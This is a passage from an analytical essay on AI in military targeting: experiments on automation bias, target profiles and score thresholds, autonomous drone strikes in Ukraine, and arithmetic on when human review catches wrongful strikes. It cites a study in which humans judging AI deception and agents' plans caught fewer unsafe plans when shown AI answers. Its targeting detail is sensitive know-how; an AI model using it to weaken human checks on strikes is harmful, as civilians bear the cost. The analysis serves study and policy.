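If the curve is right, a short introductory course could make a wary operator worse before further training made them better. The spread of AI since 2022 would also have moved many people from wariness towards over-reliance. But the evidence for the upper end of the curve is thin. "Background" combined a two-question quiz with measures of how much people had heard about AI and used it, and only 25 of the 9,000 respondents got the quiz right. Most of those near the top had therefore used AI or read about it a lot without necessarily understanding it. The study also didn't assign anyone to learn about AI, so people who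 chose to do so may have differed in other ways.

The later study does little to settle the matter. The cadets scored much higher on background than the young civilians, and 33 of the 236 answered both quiz questions correctly. Yet within the combined sample, background did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The model tested for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a rise followed by a fall. Even so, it is too early to credit the cadets' performance to their lessons about AI. They may have learned to be cautious with any source. In the same survey, more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while more civilians agreed than disagreed.

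### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, came closer to a real targeting decision than a survey on identifying aircraft, which has no consequences. Its two experiments replicated the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in targeting, and asked 2,015 Israeli military personnel to judge proposed strikes. Some received intelligence attributed to the software and others received intelligence attributed to human officers.

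*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that military personnel were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers than from AI, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. There was no evidence of automation bias. This is the best evidence so far against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes, because the sample was large, the participants were military personnel, and their task was to decide whether to approve strikes.

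However, "no automation bias" here means only that decision-makers did not defer more to intelligence from AI than to intelligence from human analysts. This is the comparison described in the project's outline, University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. The experiment shows which source personnel trusted more, but not whether they trusted either one the right amount. A reviewer who approved nearly every strike from both sources would show no bias on this test but would still be a poor safeguard. Approving fewer strikes based on the AI's intelligence is a mistake only if that intelligence is as good as the human officers'.

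In the second experiment, personnel also saw some of the information behind the recommendation, and the gap between AI and human sources disappeared. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, these explanations reduced aversion and encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations. A reader who commented on Schneier's post describes the explanations as three items of source data attached to each strike.

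Explanations that make people trust a machine more do not necessarily help them catch its mistakes. To do that, explanations would need to raise approval of good recommendations more than approval of bad ones. The Airwars analyst also had supporting evidence, and it made a doubtful score look solid. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Shereshevsky stresses that his is one study with clear limits, and calls for more research on when reliance rises and falls.

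Decisions also varied with the reviewers' personal characteristics. According to the same reader's summary of the paper's tables, personnel who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and people with conservative politics. Those more comfortable with technology were more certain of their decisions. These are correlations, and vengeful people may also have thought the targets more dangerous. But they suggest that two officers may respond differently to the same recommendation, and that a reviewer added to catch the machine's errors may also bring a wish for revenge to the decision.

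Another of Schneier's readers wondered how soldiers so wary of AI could be the same ones who reportedly approved targets in Gaza in as little as 20 seconds. People may be more careful when researchers are watching, or the soldiers in Gaza may have been following orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures require staff to trust software more than it deserves, the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than from individual bias. None of these experiments put participants under such orders.

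### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

The Israeli personnel clearly distinguished between human and artificial sources, while the West Point cadets barely did. In another study, cadets treated the two alike even after working with one of them for three months. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) assigned 62 American military cadets either a robot or a human adviser to help with simulated command tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. At the end, each cadet had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war, on a scale of five options.

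After their first choice, the cadets received written advice to minimise total deaths, which on this scale meant sacrificing all the civilians and saving all the soldiers. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser and ten of the 21 with a human one changed their answer, about 48 per cent of each group. The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, 16 of them back to their first choice.

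The advice concerned values and contained no new facts about a target. The result is still uncomfortable, because the law requires commanders to weigh civilian harm, and a short message changed how nearly half of these future officers weighed it. The experiment may exaggerate the effect of advice, since all the cadets received it and some might have changed their answers simply because the researchers asked again. The choice between four and six million deaths was also far from anything they were likely to face. However, the experiment gives no sign that these cadets resisted a machine's advice more than a person's.

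The contrast with Israel may have arisen because the Israeli personnel were judging whether intelligence was reliable enough to justify killing people, whereas the American cadets could assess a moral argument for themselves, regardless of who made it. The samples are too different to be sure.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

Australian researchers tested a simpler form of assistance, software that appeared to name what was on the screen but did not recommend strikes. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), officer cadets played a gunner operating a remote weapon from 500 metres away to protect colleagues on foot. The scenario was set in a hostile area where civilians also carried weapons, and the cadets could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

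Each cadet watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, and clicked a mouse to shoot. In some, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In others, a person walked past with a gun or a phone. The researchers added labels imitating those of Athena AI, a commercial system that detects and names objects. Some clips had a correct label, some an incorrect one and some none.

In a first round with 54 cadets, the labels had no significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for a second round with 27 other cadets. The overall share of right decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no significant effect.

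For the clearer clips from the cabin, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues estimated that cadets had a 94 per cent chance of deciding correctly when a person in military clothing held a rifle and the label was wrong. When the same person held a camera, the chance was 32 per cent. The correct decision was then to hold fire, so cadets would have shot about two-thirds of the people with cameras. In the blurred clips, they would have shot four-fifths. The researchers attribute these errors to the camera's unusual shape. Correct labels did not significantly improve the cadets' decisions, so obedience to wrong labels does not seem to explain the errors.

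The paper also describes the cadets as hesitant to shoot, because 96 per cent of decisions to hold fire in the clearer clips were right, against 69 per cent of decisions to shoot. It treats the first figure as the success rate for people who should not be shot and the second as the rate for people who should. That is hard to reconcile with what happened to the people with cameras. The figures make more sense as the share of each kind of decision that was correct. On that reading, the cadets were nearly always right when they held fire, but they were too ready to shoot, since about three in ten of their shots were at someone who was unarmed.

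In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter account of the same experiments, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues give two reasons why the labels had so little influence. They had warned participants that labels could be wrong, and people tend to trust their own eyes over second-hand information. Many cadets also said that they stopped trusting the AI after noticing its first mistake, even when later labels were correct. Most remained confident when they had made the wrong decision, and confidence was higher in the blurred clips than in the clear ones.

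With so few cadets, the study could easily have missed a real effect. In the blurred clips from the cabin, the estimated share of right decisions about an armed person in military clothing was about 70 per cent without a label, 87 per cent with a wrong label and 90 per cent with a correct one. These differences are large but too uncertain to count as a finding. Cadets in the blurred round were also more likely to say that correct labels had helped them and that wrong ones had hindered them. The experiment shows that soldiers can ignore AI labels, but it does not show that labels have no influence when visibility is poor.

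### Why the experiments disagree

People seem to rely on a machine most when they have little evidence of their own. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol, and the least confident deferred to the machine most often. By contrast, the Australian cadets could watch a person for 20 seconds, and the West Point cadets could compare an aircraft with a guide. Target nomination software often uses information that the reviewer cannot check by looking, such as years of phone records. An officer may be able to overrule the software's label on a rifle but have no independent opinion about whether somebody's contacts make him a fighter. Experiments with visible objects therefore probably overstate how well people would review nominations based on such records.

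Seeing a system's mistakes also seems to matter more than being warned about them. Holbrook's robot told participants that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs, but most still deferred to it when it disagreed, and they never found out when it was wrong. The Australian cadets had a similar warning, but could then see labels that contradicted what was in front of them. In war, feedback is often late or missing, particularly on whether a person killed was a combatant. An operator may therefore go on trusting a poor system for a long time.

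The accuracy of the advice limits what we can learn about either bias from these experiments. At West Point, in Australia and in Holbrook's study, the machine's advice was right about half the time, no better than guessing. People who ignored it did no worse on average, so the Australian cadets' indifference was reasonable, though it would be a mistake with a system that was right nine times in ten. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest setting accuracy at 80 per cent in future tests. That might make the advice more useful but also increase automation bias, given the earlier finding that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate.

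People may also be less likely to follow a machine's recommendation if they commit to an answer before seeing it, because they then have to change their minds and not just agree. The West Point cadets answered first and rarely switched. Holbrook's participants also answered first but switched most of the time, so committing to an answer does little to keep someone who is unsure from switching. Targeting software usually shows reviewers the nomination before they have formed a view. None of these studies compared the two orders on the same task, and the West Point error rates may understate the errors of reviewers who see the machine's answer first.

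Higher stakes made the Israeli personnel more wary of AI, which agrees with other research on algorithm aversion. This finding also counts against what Dobos and colleagues call "moral buffering", in which people follow a machine so that they can share the blame if things go wrong. If this were the main influence, personnel should have welcomed the software's recommendation most when many civilians might die, but that was when they were more wary of it. Yet Holbrook's participants still deferred to a robot despite reminders about dead children. High stakes may make people want better evidence without giving them the confidence to reject bad advice when they have no other information.

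Time pressure, often blamed for over-reliance, cannot explain the main difference between the studies. Holbrook's participants relied on the machine most, even though they could take as long as they liked over the final picture. The West Point cadets had ten seconds or less for their first answer and relied on it little. Australian cadets complained that their clips were too slow. Time pressure may still matter in combat, where a crew may have a minute to understand several conflicting signals at once, but the studies did not test that kind of pressure.

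These studies also tested alert people working for minutes. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* examined tired people looking for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their performance at times of day when they were alert, but when they used it, their detection did not get worse as they tired. Fatigue made them more confident in their false alarms. A tired operator might therefore perform adequately on average but be harder to convince of a mistake.

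None of the participants was in danger, and no experiment could ethically have made them believe they were. It is also unclear how real danger would affect their decisions. A frightened crew might accept any warning that could save their lives, as the Patriot crew did with the British Tornado. Or fear might strengthen a belief they already held, as it seems to have done on the Vincennes.

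## How do human choices before launch shape what a weapon selects?

In the experiments, people saw a machine's choice and could reject it. An autonomous weapon may attack without giving anyone that chance. People have still made most of the decisions that determine what it hits, but they made them before launch, without knowing exactly who or what the weapon would find.

In NATO's targeting procedure, the alliance's political council first decides which kinds of target planners may consider. Staff then narrow the candidates by military value, quality of intelligence, legality and the weapons available. The legal scholar Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an autonomous weapon takes over only near the end of this process, when it compares objects with a description that people have given it. Sari therefore argues that target selection is never fully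 automatic. People choose a class of targets, such as enemy radars, and the weapon's software picks a target within that class.

### Labels and target profiles

Software that recognises objects in pictures learns its classes from labelled images. People label what each of thousands of images shows, and a learning program finds patterns that separate one labelled thing from another. The choice of categories matters as much as how carefully people apply them. If labellers use one label for all trucks, the software cannot learn to tell an army truck from a grain lorry. If they label burnt-out tanks as tanks, it will identify wrecks as tanks too.

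Fighters are harder to label than vehicles because images don't show whether somebody belongs to an army. Labellers have to use a visible substitute, such as carrying a rifle, so the software will pick out armed civilians too. Software that scores people from phone and social media records has to learn from examples of known fighters. If an army includes cooks and police officers among those examples, the software will also pick out people whose records resemble theirs. Airwars warns that such models often classify civilians as combatants. When a broad definition of "fighter" causes the error, an analyst who checks one person's score may find nothing wrong with it.

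The training examples also need to resemble the place where the weapon will operate. The South Korean company Hanwha Aerospace trained the software in its Cheongeom anti-tank missile on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would make less than ten hours of film and question whether that is enough. Running time is a poor measure, because neighbouring frames in a film are almost identical, and the software could learn far more from 800,000 carefully chosen pictures. It matters more whether the frames include snow, camouflage netting and civilian vehicles similar in shape to tanks.

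Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group pressing Congress to regulate military AI, gives the example of a model trained on aerial images of Houston, which would do badly over Russia or Germany. Such a model can give wrong answers with high confidence, and the operator gets no warning that the landscape is unfamiliar to it. Ukraine has tried to avoid this by training publicly available models on classified battlefield data, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025). The training has to continue because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys. CNAS counts the sensor, the targeting process and the munition as parts of a weapon system. On that view, each retraining produces a partly new weapon, even if the drone looks the same.

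The choices people make before launch go into the target profile, the set of sensor features that a weapon treats as marking a target. *'Target profiles' as a basis for rules relating to autonomy* (Moyes, 2019) defines it as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the examples of the shape, heat or radar signature, speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. A profile always simplifies what its makers have in mind. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Soldiers who lay an anti-personnel mine want to hit enemy soldiers, but its profile may be only a certain weight on a plate, which a farmer also matches. Better sensors reduce this mismatch but do not eliminate it. Article 36, the British campaign group for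 which Moyes wrote his paper, stresses that a machine does not really recognise a person *as* a person.

In older weapons, engineers wrote the profile as explicit rules. British investigators could therefore explain that a Patriot battery mistook a Tornado for a missile because the aircraft's flight path met the criteria for one. A trained model learns its rules from data, and often nobody can write them down. This makes it harder to predict what the weapon will attack. Moyes notes that operators rely on the profile to understand what a system can do, but with a trained model they may know little more than the name of the category, such as "military truck".

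### Where to set the threshold

Recognition software typically gives each object a score, and somebody decides the threshold, which is how high the score must be for the object to count as a match. Software that ranks people, such as Israel's Lavender, needs a similar threshold. Suppose drones search a supply road used by 100 military trucks and 900 civilian ones, and their software scores each truck from 0 to 1. The table gives invented but plausible results for two thresholds, and then for the same software on a city road with far fewer military trucks. Precision is the share of matches that are lawful targets.

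| Road | Threshold | Military trucks matched | Civilian trucks matched | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply road (100 military, 900 civilian) | 0.9 | 60 | 9 | 87% |
| Supply road (100 military, 900 civilian) | 0.7 | 85 | 90 | 49% |
| City road (10 military, 990 civilian) | 0.9 | 6 | 10 | 38% |

Lowering the threshold on the supply road from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 25 military trucks and 81 civilian ones, more than three false matches for each true one. The lower threshold adds every truck that scored between those values, military or civilian. The software cannot separate them any further because the score already includes everything it has learned about the difference.

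On the city road, precision falls to 38 per cent with the same software and threshold, because there are far more harmless objects for every real target. Patriot's false alarms had the same cause. A threshold of 0.9 therefore does not mean that a match is 90 per cent likely to be right, and good results on a test range full of tanks are a poor guide to how a weapon will perform in a town.

No threshold suits every weapon. A low threshold makes sense for a warship's defences, because the ship may sink if they fail to recognise an incoming missile, and there may be few innocent objects nearby to mistake for one. A low threshold would be reckless on a road full of lorries. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how many wrongful attacks to accept for each additional real target, even if the choice looks technical.

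### Exclusions, limits and activation

People can also program a weapon not to attack certain things. NATO staff keep a no-strike list, and programmers could turn a listed hospital's coordinates into a zone that a drone must not attack. This protects buildings already recorded, but not a clinic that opened yesterday or a moving ambulance. To spare the ambulance, the software has to recognise it, which takes another set of labels and another threshold. A *lower* threshold is the cautious choice here because it spares more ambulances, though it also spares some army vans that look like them.

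Commanders can limit the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Suppose 900 new civilian trucks use the supply road each day and the threshold stays at 0.9. Leaving drones to hunt there for ten days instead of one would raise the expected number of wrong matches from 9 to 90. Enlarging the area would also add wrong matches, and might include the city road, where precision is much lower. A cap on attacks limits the total harm but not the share of attacks that are mistakes. Ten attacks at 87 per cent precision would still hit about one civilian truck.

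Armed forces have mostly kept these limits tight. According to the ICRC, they use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. The ICRC worries that armed forces are now relaxing the limits on where they use such weapons and what they use them against.

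The last of these decisions is to activate the weapon. Article 36 (2019) describes attacks whose planners "do not stipulate specific times and places" for the use of force, and instead rely on sensors and stored profiles to determine them later. The officer who activates the weapon may be the first person to consider whether its profile suits a particular place and day. That officer may not know which pictures the model was trained on or who set the threshold, and cannot correct a bad label, but can still decide that the weapon is unsuitable for that place and day.

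### Who chooses the radar, the missile and the truck?

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its target profile is a pattern of radar emissions. People choose the kinds of radar to attack and the area to search, and the software selects the particular radar. The enemy can also affect the selection by switching a radar off, because it then no longer matches the profile. Few civilians operate anything that resembles a military radar, but an airport radar with similar signals could match if nobody had excluded it. The Harpy's main weakness is that hours can pass between launch and attack.

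The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy put into service in 1980, defends a ship at close range. According to Sari, it searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed the target, without an operator's input. Its target profile depends largely on movement, since an anti-ship missile is a small object approaching the ship very fast. The engineers and the navy chose this class of target when they wrote the profile, and the crew accept it when they switch on the automatic mode. The software then chooses the particular missile. A supervisor can suspend the attack, but may have only seconds to do so. Because the gun covers only the space around its own ship, the crew have a much better idea of what it might hit than somebody who launched a Harpy hours earlier. However, a friendly aircraft can still match rules about movement, as the Patriot shoot-downs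 showed.

With many of the drones now flying in Ukraine, a person picks the particular target and software completes the final approach. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics sells a module that does this, Underdog. The pilot flies the drone normally, selects the target in an on-screen window and lets the software close the distance (DroneXL, 2026). Early versions worked from 400 metres, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in about 14 seconds.

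A New York Times report in the AI Incident Database describes such an attack on a building in Borysivka, after Russian jamming had defeated earlier attempts. The crew used a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. One man checked the camera image, then a digital map, and agreed that they had found the right building. The pilot said "Locked in" and flipped a switch, and the drone continued its attack after losing its radio link. The crew chose the building, so the attack was not autonomous. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), the Russian developers of the Tyuvik drone likewise say that operators determine the target and the drone strikes it on its own.

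The pilot has less of a role in choosing the target when the software finds it first. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, 2025) put the average range for recognising targets in combat at one kilometre, up from 300 metres. In a report for Radio Svoboda, Martyshchenko (2026) quotes an enthusiastic user who says that you may not even see the target, while the AI sees it from a kilometre away and already has a square around it. A pilot who examines the object in the square is checking the software's suggestion, but if the pilot accepts the square without being able to see the object, the software has in effect chosen the particular target.

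Some drones no longer need a person to approve the target they have picked out. TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (2026) reports that Ukrainian units have been using AI-enhanced drones against Russian cargo trucks, fuel tankers and railway cars far behind the front. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says that the Hornet, a drone used against Russian convoys, can pick out a truck or armoured vehicle without any link to its pilot. If he is right, people choose the class of target and the stretch of road, and the drone selects the truck, much as a Harpy selects a radar.

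It is unclear how often Hornets have attacked this way. Videos of their strikes suggest some were still sending pictures back, so a pilot may have been able to watch or intervene. Meduza (2026) reported in August that both sides had used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator had chosen the target, and that fully autonomous selection was still experimental.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

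One of those experiments killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Russian operators had programmed a small Molniya drone to fly to a particular petrol station, according to Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. The drone's software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, once it was near the station. The drone crashed into a wall on its way there and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men.

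The claim that the attack was autonomous comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and experts. The drones had no antennas and sent no radio signals, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would send none either. The code they recovered is better evidence. They say it showed what kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Reporters also photographed minicomputers in the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that they were its products.

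If that account is correct, people chose the petrol station and the class of object to hit there, and left only the choice of tank to the software. The drone may never have reached that step. Sending an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city endangered civilians more than any other decision. A pilot with the same orders might have flown more accurately but would have attacked the same place. Requiring a person to approve each strike protects civilians only if that person is trying to spare them.

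Russia has continued to develop such weapons. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia attacked Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. Some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. But autonomous guidance may mean only that a drone can navigate without satellites, so the Kyiv attack does not by itself show that the drones chose their targets.

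### What nobody can know at launch

Enemy soldiers may surrender after the weapon's launch. A target profile based on the shape of a tank will still match the tank after its crew have raised a white flag. Engineers could train software to look for white flags, but people surrender in many ways, and the software would have to recognise them in bad light from a fast-moving drone. The ICRC considers attacks on people especially difficult because their legal protection can change just before a strike.

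It raises a similar concern about civilian objects that become lawful targets only because of how people use them. A truck carrying shells may look exactly like one carrying flour. This is a serious problem for a drone that hunts trucks and a much smaller one for the Harpy, because an enemy's military radar is a lawful kind of target however it is being used.

Civilians may also enter the area. A target profile usually describes only the target, and a sensor that detects only radar signals cannot detect a bus parked beside the radar. The Harpy's narrow profile makes it less likely to attack the wrong kind of object, but does not protect people near the radar it attacks.

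Enemies build decoys to match the profile, so raising the threshold offers little protection against a good one, which may score higher than a muddy, half-hidden tank. CSIS reports that AI can detect some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. But CEPA, a think tank in Washington, reports that trees confuse targeting software and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators have to check what it has locked on to. Both reports can be true, because people and software can make different mistakes.

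The wider situation may also change. Friendly troops may advance into the search area, or the two sides may agree to a ceasefire, which a drone's camera cannot detect.

The ICRC says commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, and allow for changes they can reasonably foresee. That is realistic for a gun guarding a ship in open water, but much less so for a drone searching a main road for a day. Sari objects that the legal duty to verify a target concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully carry it out before the weapon has found that target. After activation, either the software or a person does the remaining checks.

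A person who checks late can use information that did not exist at launch, such as a radio message that a unit has surrendered or a second camera's view of the street. At Borysivka, the crew could use their map to confirm the target without relying on the drone's software. Looking again at the same blurred picture, with the software's square already on it, adds less, though the person may still notice that the software has marked a puddle.

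The checker also needs a way to stop the attack, but jamming often cuts the radio link near the target, where a last look would be most useful. A force can program its drones to abandon the attack when the link fails, but it then loses many of the strikes it bought the software to make. If it lets them continue, the last human check comes before the pilot flips the switch. The situation can still change during the rest of the flight, which takes about 14 seconds from 400 metres and 36 seconds from a kilometre.

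## When does human approval reduce wrongful strikes?

Whether a person's final approval reduces wrongful strikes depends on how many target nominations are wrong, how many of those the reviewer catches, how many good ones the reviewer refuses, and how many nominations the force tries to get through. The targeting examples use simple arithmetic to show how these factors interact, with illustrative figures that do not describe any real system.

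### A thousand nominations

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets at 90 per cent precision, so 900 are lawful and 100 are not. A careful reviewer rejects 60 per cent of the unlawful targets and 10 per cent of the lawful ones. A hurried reviewer rejects 10 per cent of the unlawful targets and 2 per cent of the lawful ones.

| Review | Nominations considered | Wrong strikes | Right strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong |
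|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Hurried | 1,000 | 90 | 882 | 9.3% |
| Careful | 1,000 | 40 | 810 | 4.7% |
| Careful | 100 | 4 | 81 | 4.7% |

A rule that a person must approve every strike allows any of the last three results. The hurried reviewer follows the rule but prevents only ten wrong strikes out of 100.

The last row shows the case where careful review is slow and staff can review only 100 nominations in the time they have. Wrong strikes then fall from 100 to 4. Most of that fall comes from the limit on volume, since attacking 100 targets without checking any of them would cut wrong strikes to 10. Careful checking reduces them from 10 to 4.

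The limit also prevents most of the correct strikes, and it does not change the share of strikes that are wrong. If the staff later review the other 900 nominations with the same care, the total will still reach 40 wrong strikes. A slower pace spares people only if the force attacks fewer targets in total or uses the extra time to improve the list.

A commander could instead tell the same staff to hurry through all 1,000. Compared with carefully reviewing 100, this adds 801 correct strikes and 86 wrong ones. Hurrying is better only if a wrong strike is less than about 9.3 times as bad as missing a lawful target.

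### How bad must a wrong strike be?

The same reasoning gives a general condition for when review is worth having. Let *p* be precision, *d* the share of wrong nominations that the reviewer catches, and *a* the share of right ones that the reviewer refuses. For any one nomination, the chance that review prevents a wrong strike is (1 − *p*) × *d*, and the chance that it stops a right one is *p* × *a*. Review therefore reduces the total cost if

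(1 − *p*) × *d* × cost of a wrong strike > *p* × *a* × cost of a missed target.

At 90 per cent precision, the careful reviewer catches 60 wrong nominations but refuses 90 right ones. Review is therefore worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than 1.5 times (90 ÷ 60) as bad as a missed target. At 99 per cent precision, the list contains only ten wrong nominations. The reviewer is just as accurate as before, but now catches six wrong nominations and refuses 99 right ones, so a wrong strike must be more than 16.5 times (99 ÷ 6) as bad as a missed target for review to be worthwhile.

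At 90 per cent precision, the ratio for the hurried reviewer is 1.8, not much worse than for the careful one. Hurried review is a poor safeguard mainly because it catches so few wrongful nominations. A reviewer who rejected nominations at random would need a ratio of 9, and at that ratio the force would do just as well by attacking nothing on the list.

Averages don't show the large differences between targets. Hitting a school is far worse than hitting an empty lorry, so a reviewer who overlooks most small mistakes but reliably notices schools is more useful than one would conclude from *d*. Failing to stop some targets, such as an incoming anti-ship missile, is also very harmful, and *a* has to include every target that escapes or gets through while somebody is deciding.

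The law does not specify how many missed targets are acceptable to prevent one wrong strike. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that they are not attacking civilians (Wolf, 2025, *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*). Comparing wrong strikes prevented with targets missed is useful for judging what a check achieves, but an unfavourable ratio would not by itself excuse a commander from making the check.

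### Checking against the same faulty data

The value of *d* depends on what the reviewer knows that the machine does not. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency about 300 metres away. The head of the CIA told Congress that an intelligence officer had the right street address, but located it with a map-reading technique too imprecise for bombing and marked the embassy instead (Tenet (1999), in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*).

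Several sets of reviewers then approved the nomination. In three meetings, CIA reviewers never discussed how the officer had found the building. Military staff compared the coordinates with a database entry that an analyst had made for the target, a check that Tenet called a "circular process". They also looked for embassies and hospitals nearby, but every database still placed the Chinese embassy at its old address, about four miles away. Checking more carefully would not have helped much, because the coordinates agreed with every source the reviewers consulted.

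The person who did raise a doubt had no part in the review. He had heard of the nomination by chance and remembered seeing, years earlier, that the agency's headquarters was a block away. He called the task force in Naples three days before the bombing. He then found evidence to support his doubt, but left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he called again, the aircraft was on its way, and the officers in Europe thought he meant that the building was still a legitimate target.

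No targeting AI was involved in Belgrade, but anyone who checks a program's work against the outdated database it draws on faces the same problem. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary American investigation found that outdated intelligence data also led to a deadly strike on an Iranian school in February 2026. The building had once belonged to the military base next door.

The model can also include data that the targeting system and the reviewer share. Suppose half of the 100 wrong nominations come from a faulty database that the careful reviewer also relies on, and the reviewer catches none of them. The reviewer still catches 60 per cent of the other 50, or 30 in all. *d* therefore falls from 60 to 30 per cent, 70 wrong strikes go ahead, and the break-even ratio doubles to 3.

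Adding a second careful reviewer with a separate veto helps less than one might expect. The second reviewer cuts wrong strikes from 40 to 16 if the two make their mistakes independently, but only from 70 to 58 if both rely on the faulty database. Either way, the second reviewer also refuses another 81 right nominations. The shared-database case resembles the U-2 shootdown in Cuba, where a second general had the same information as the first and made no difference.

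*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives a similar hypothetical example from medicine. A hospital tests a doctor and a language model separately on 1,000 cases. The doctor is wrong in 95 and the model in 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases. Instead, both are wrong in 15, perhaps because some cases are hard for everyone. A doctor checking the model would then miss about twice as many of its mistakes as the separate error rates suggest.

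People and models can make similar errors even when neither has seen the other's answer. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found such errors in forecasts, and prompting the models to reason differently from people did not reliably fix the problem.

Seeing a machine's answer can lead people to make errors they would not otherwise share. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked 416 people to judge material such as factual claims, possible deception by AI models and the plans of AI agents. They combined the judgements in groups of three. On questions that one AI model had got wrong, groups without help were right 36.7 per cent of the time, while groups that saw candidate answers from that model were right 20.6 per cent of the time. With a second model and a different kind of help, the figure fell from 36.2 to 21.8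 per cent. The groups with help also spotted fewer unsafe plans.

Those groups did better on questions that the models had got right, so *a* fell along with *d*. Their overall accuracy therefore barely changed, and an army that measured only overall accuracy would not notice that its reviewers had become worse at catching the machine's mistakes. The study did not separate the effect of the help from other differences between the groups, and none of its participants judged targets. But its results agree with a randomised trial cited by Amoei and colleagues, in which wrong advice from a language model cut doctors' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the doctors had 20 hours of training about AI.

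Amoei and colleagues recommend that doctors record their own judgement before seeing the model's, and that any disagreement go to another doctor who has seen neither answer. Doing the same in targeting would preserve whatever independent knowledge an analyst has. It would have helped in Belgrade only if somebody had asked an analyst who knew where the embassy was.

### Limited capacity and the principle of restraint

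In the model so far, every right strike counts as a gain. In *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, the legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky give reasons to doubt this. The law of war does not require an army to attack every lawful target. Shany and Shereshevsky call the harm that the law permits a "ceiling" and the harm that an army actually does a "floor". Armies have usually stayed well below the ceiling, sometimes for moral or political reasons and sometimes because they could not find and attack everything the law allowed.

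An autonomous weapon could close this gap if its makers programmed it to attack every lawful target it found. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue in *Programmed to Obey* that this is a reason to oppose such weapons even if they never break the law. They think the argument is weaker for decision-support systems, because a person can still refuse a nominated target for any reason or none.

Shereshevsky has since described another way decision-support systems threaten what he and Shany call the principle of restraint. A traditional targeting staff might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might produce 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. The person approving them is as free to refuse as before, but would have to turn down thousands of lawful targets to keep destruction at its old level. This problem would remain even if reviewers had no automation bias and the software never made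 a mistake.

Lawful strikes can also kill civilians as collateral damage. If every second right strike killed one civilian, right strikes would kill 441 civilians after hurried review of 1,000 nominations, and about 40 after careful review of 100. Unless each wrong strike killed many people, most civilian deaths would come from attacks on lawful targets, and better identification could not prevent those deaths.

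Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical. It is an open question whether armies in bitter urban wars would do much less damage without the software. An army with too few identified targets might hold back, or it might shell whole districts. The argument also assumes that a shortage of identified targets limits how many strikes an army makes. If an army has only 100 bombs, a list of 1,000 targets will not let it make more strikes, and it may choose better targets from the longer list.

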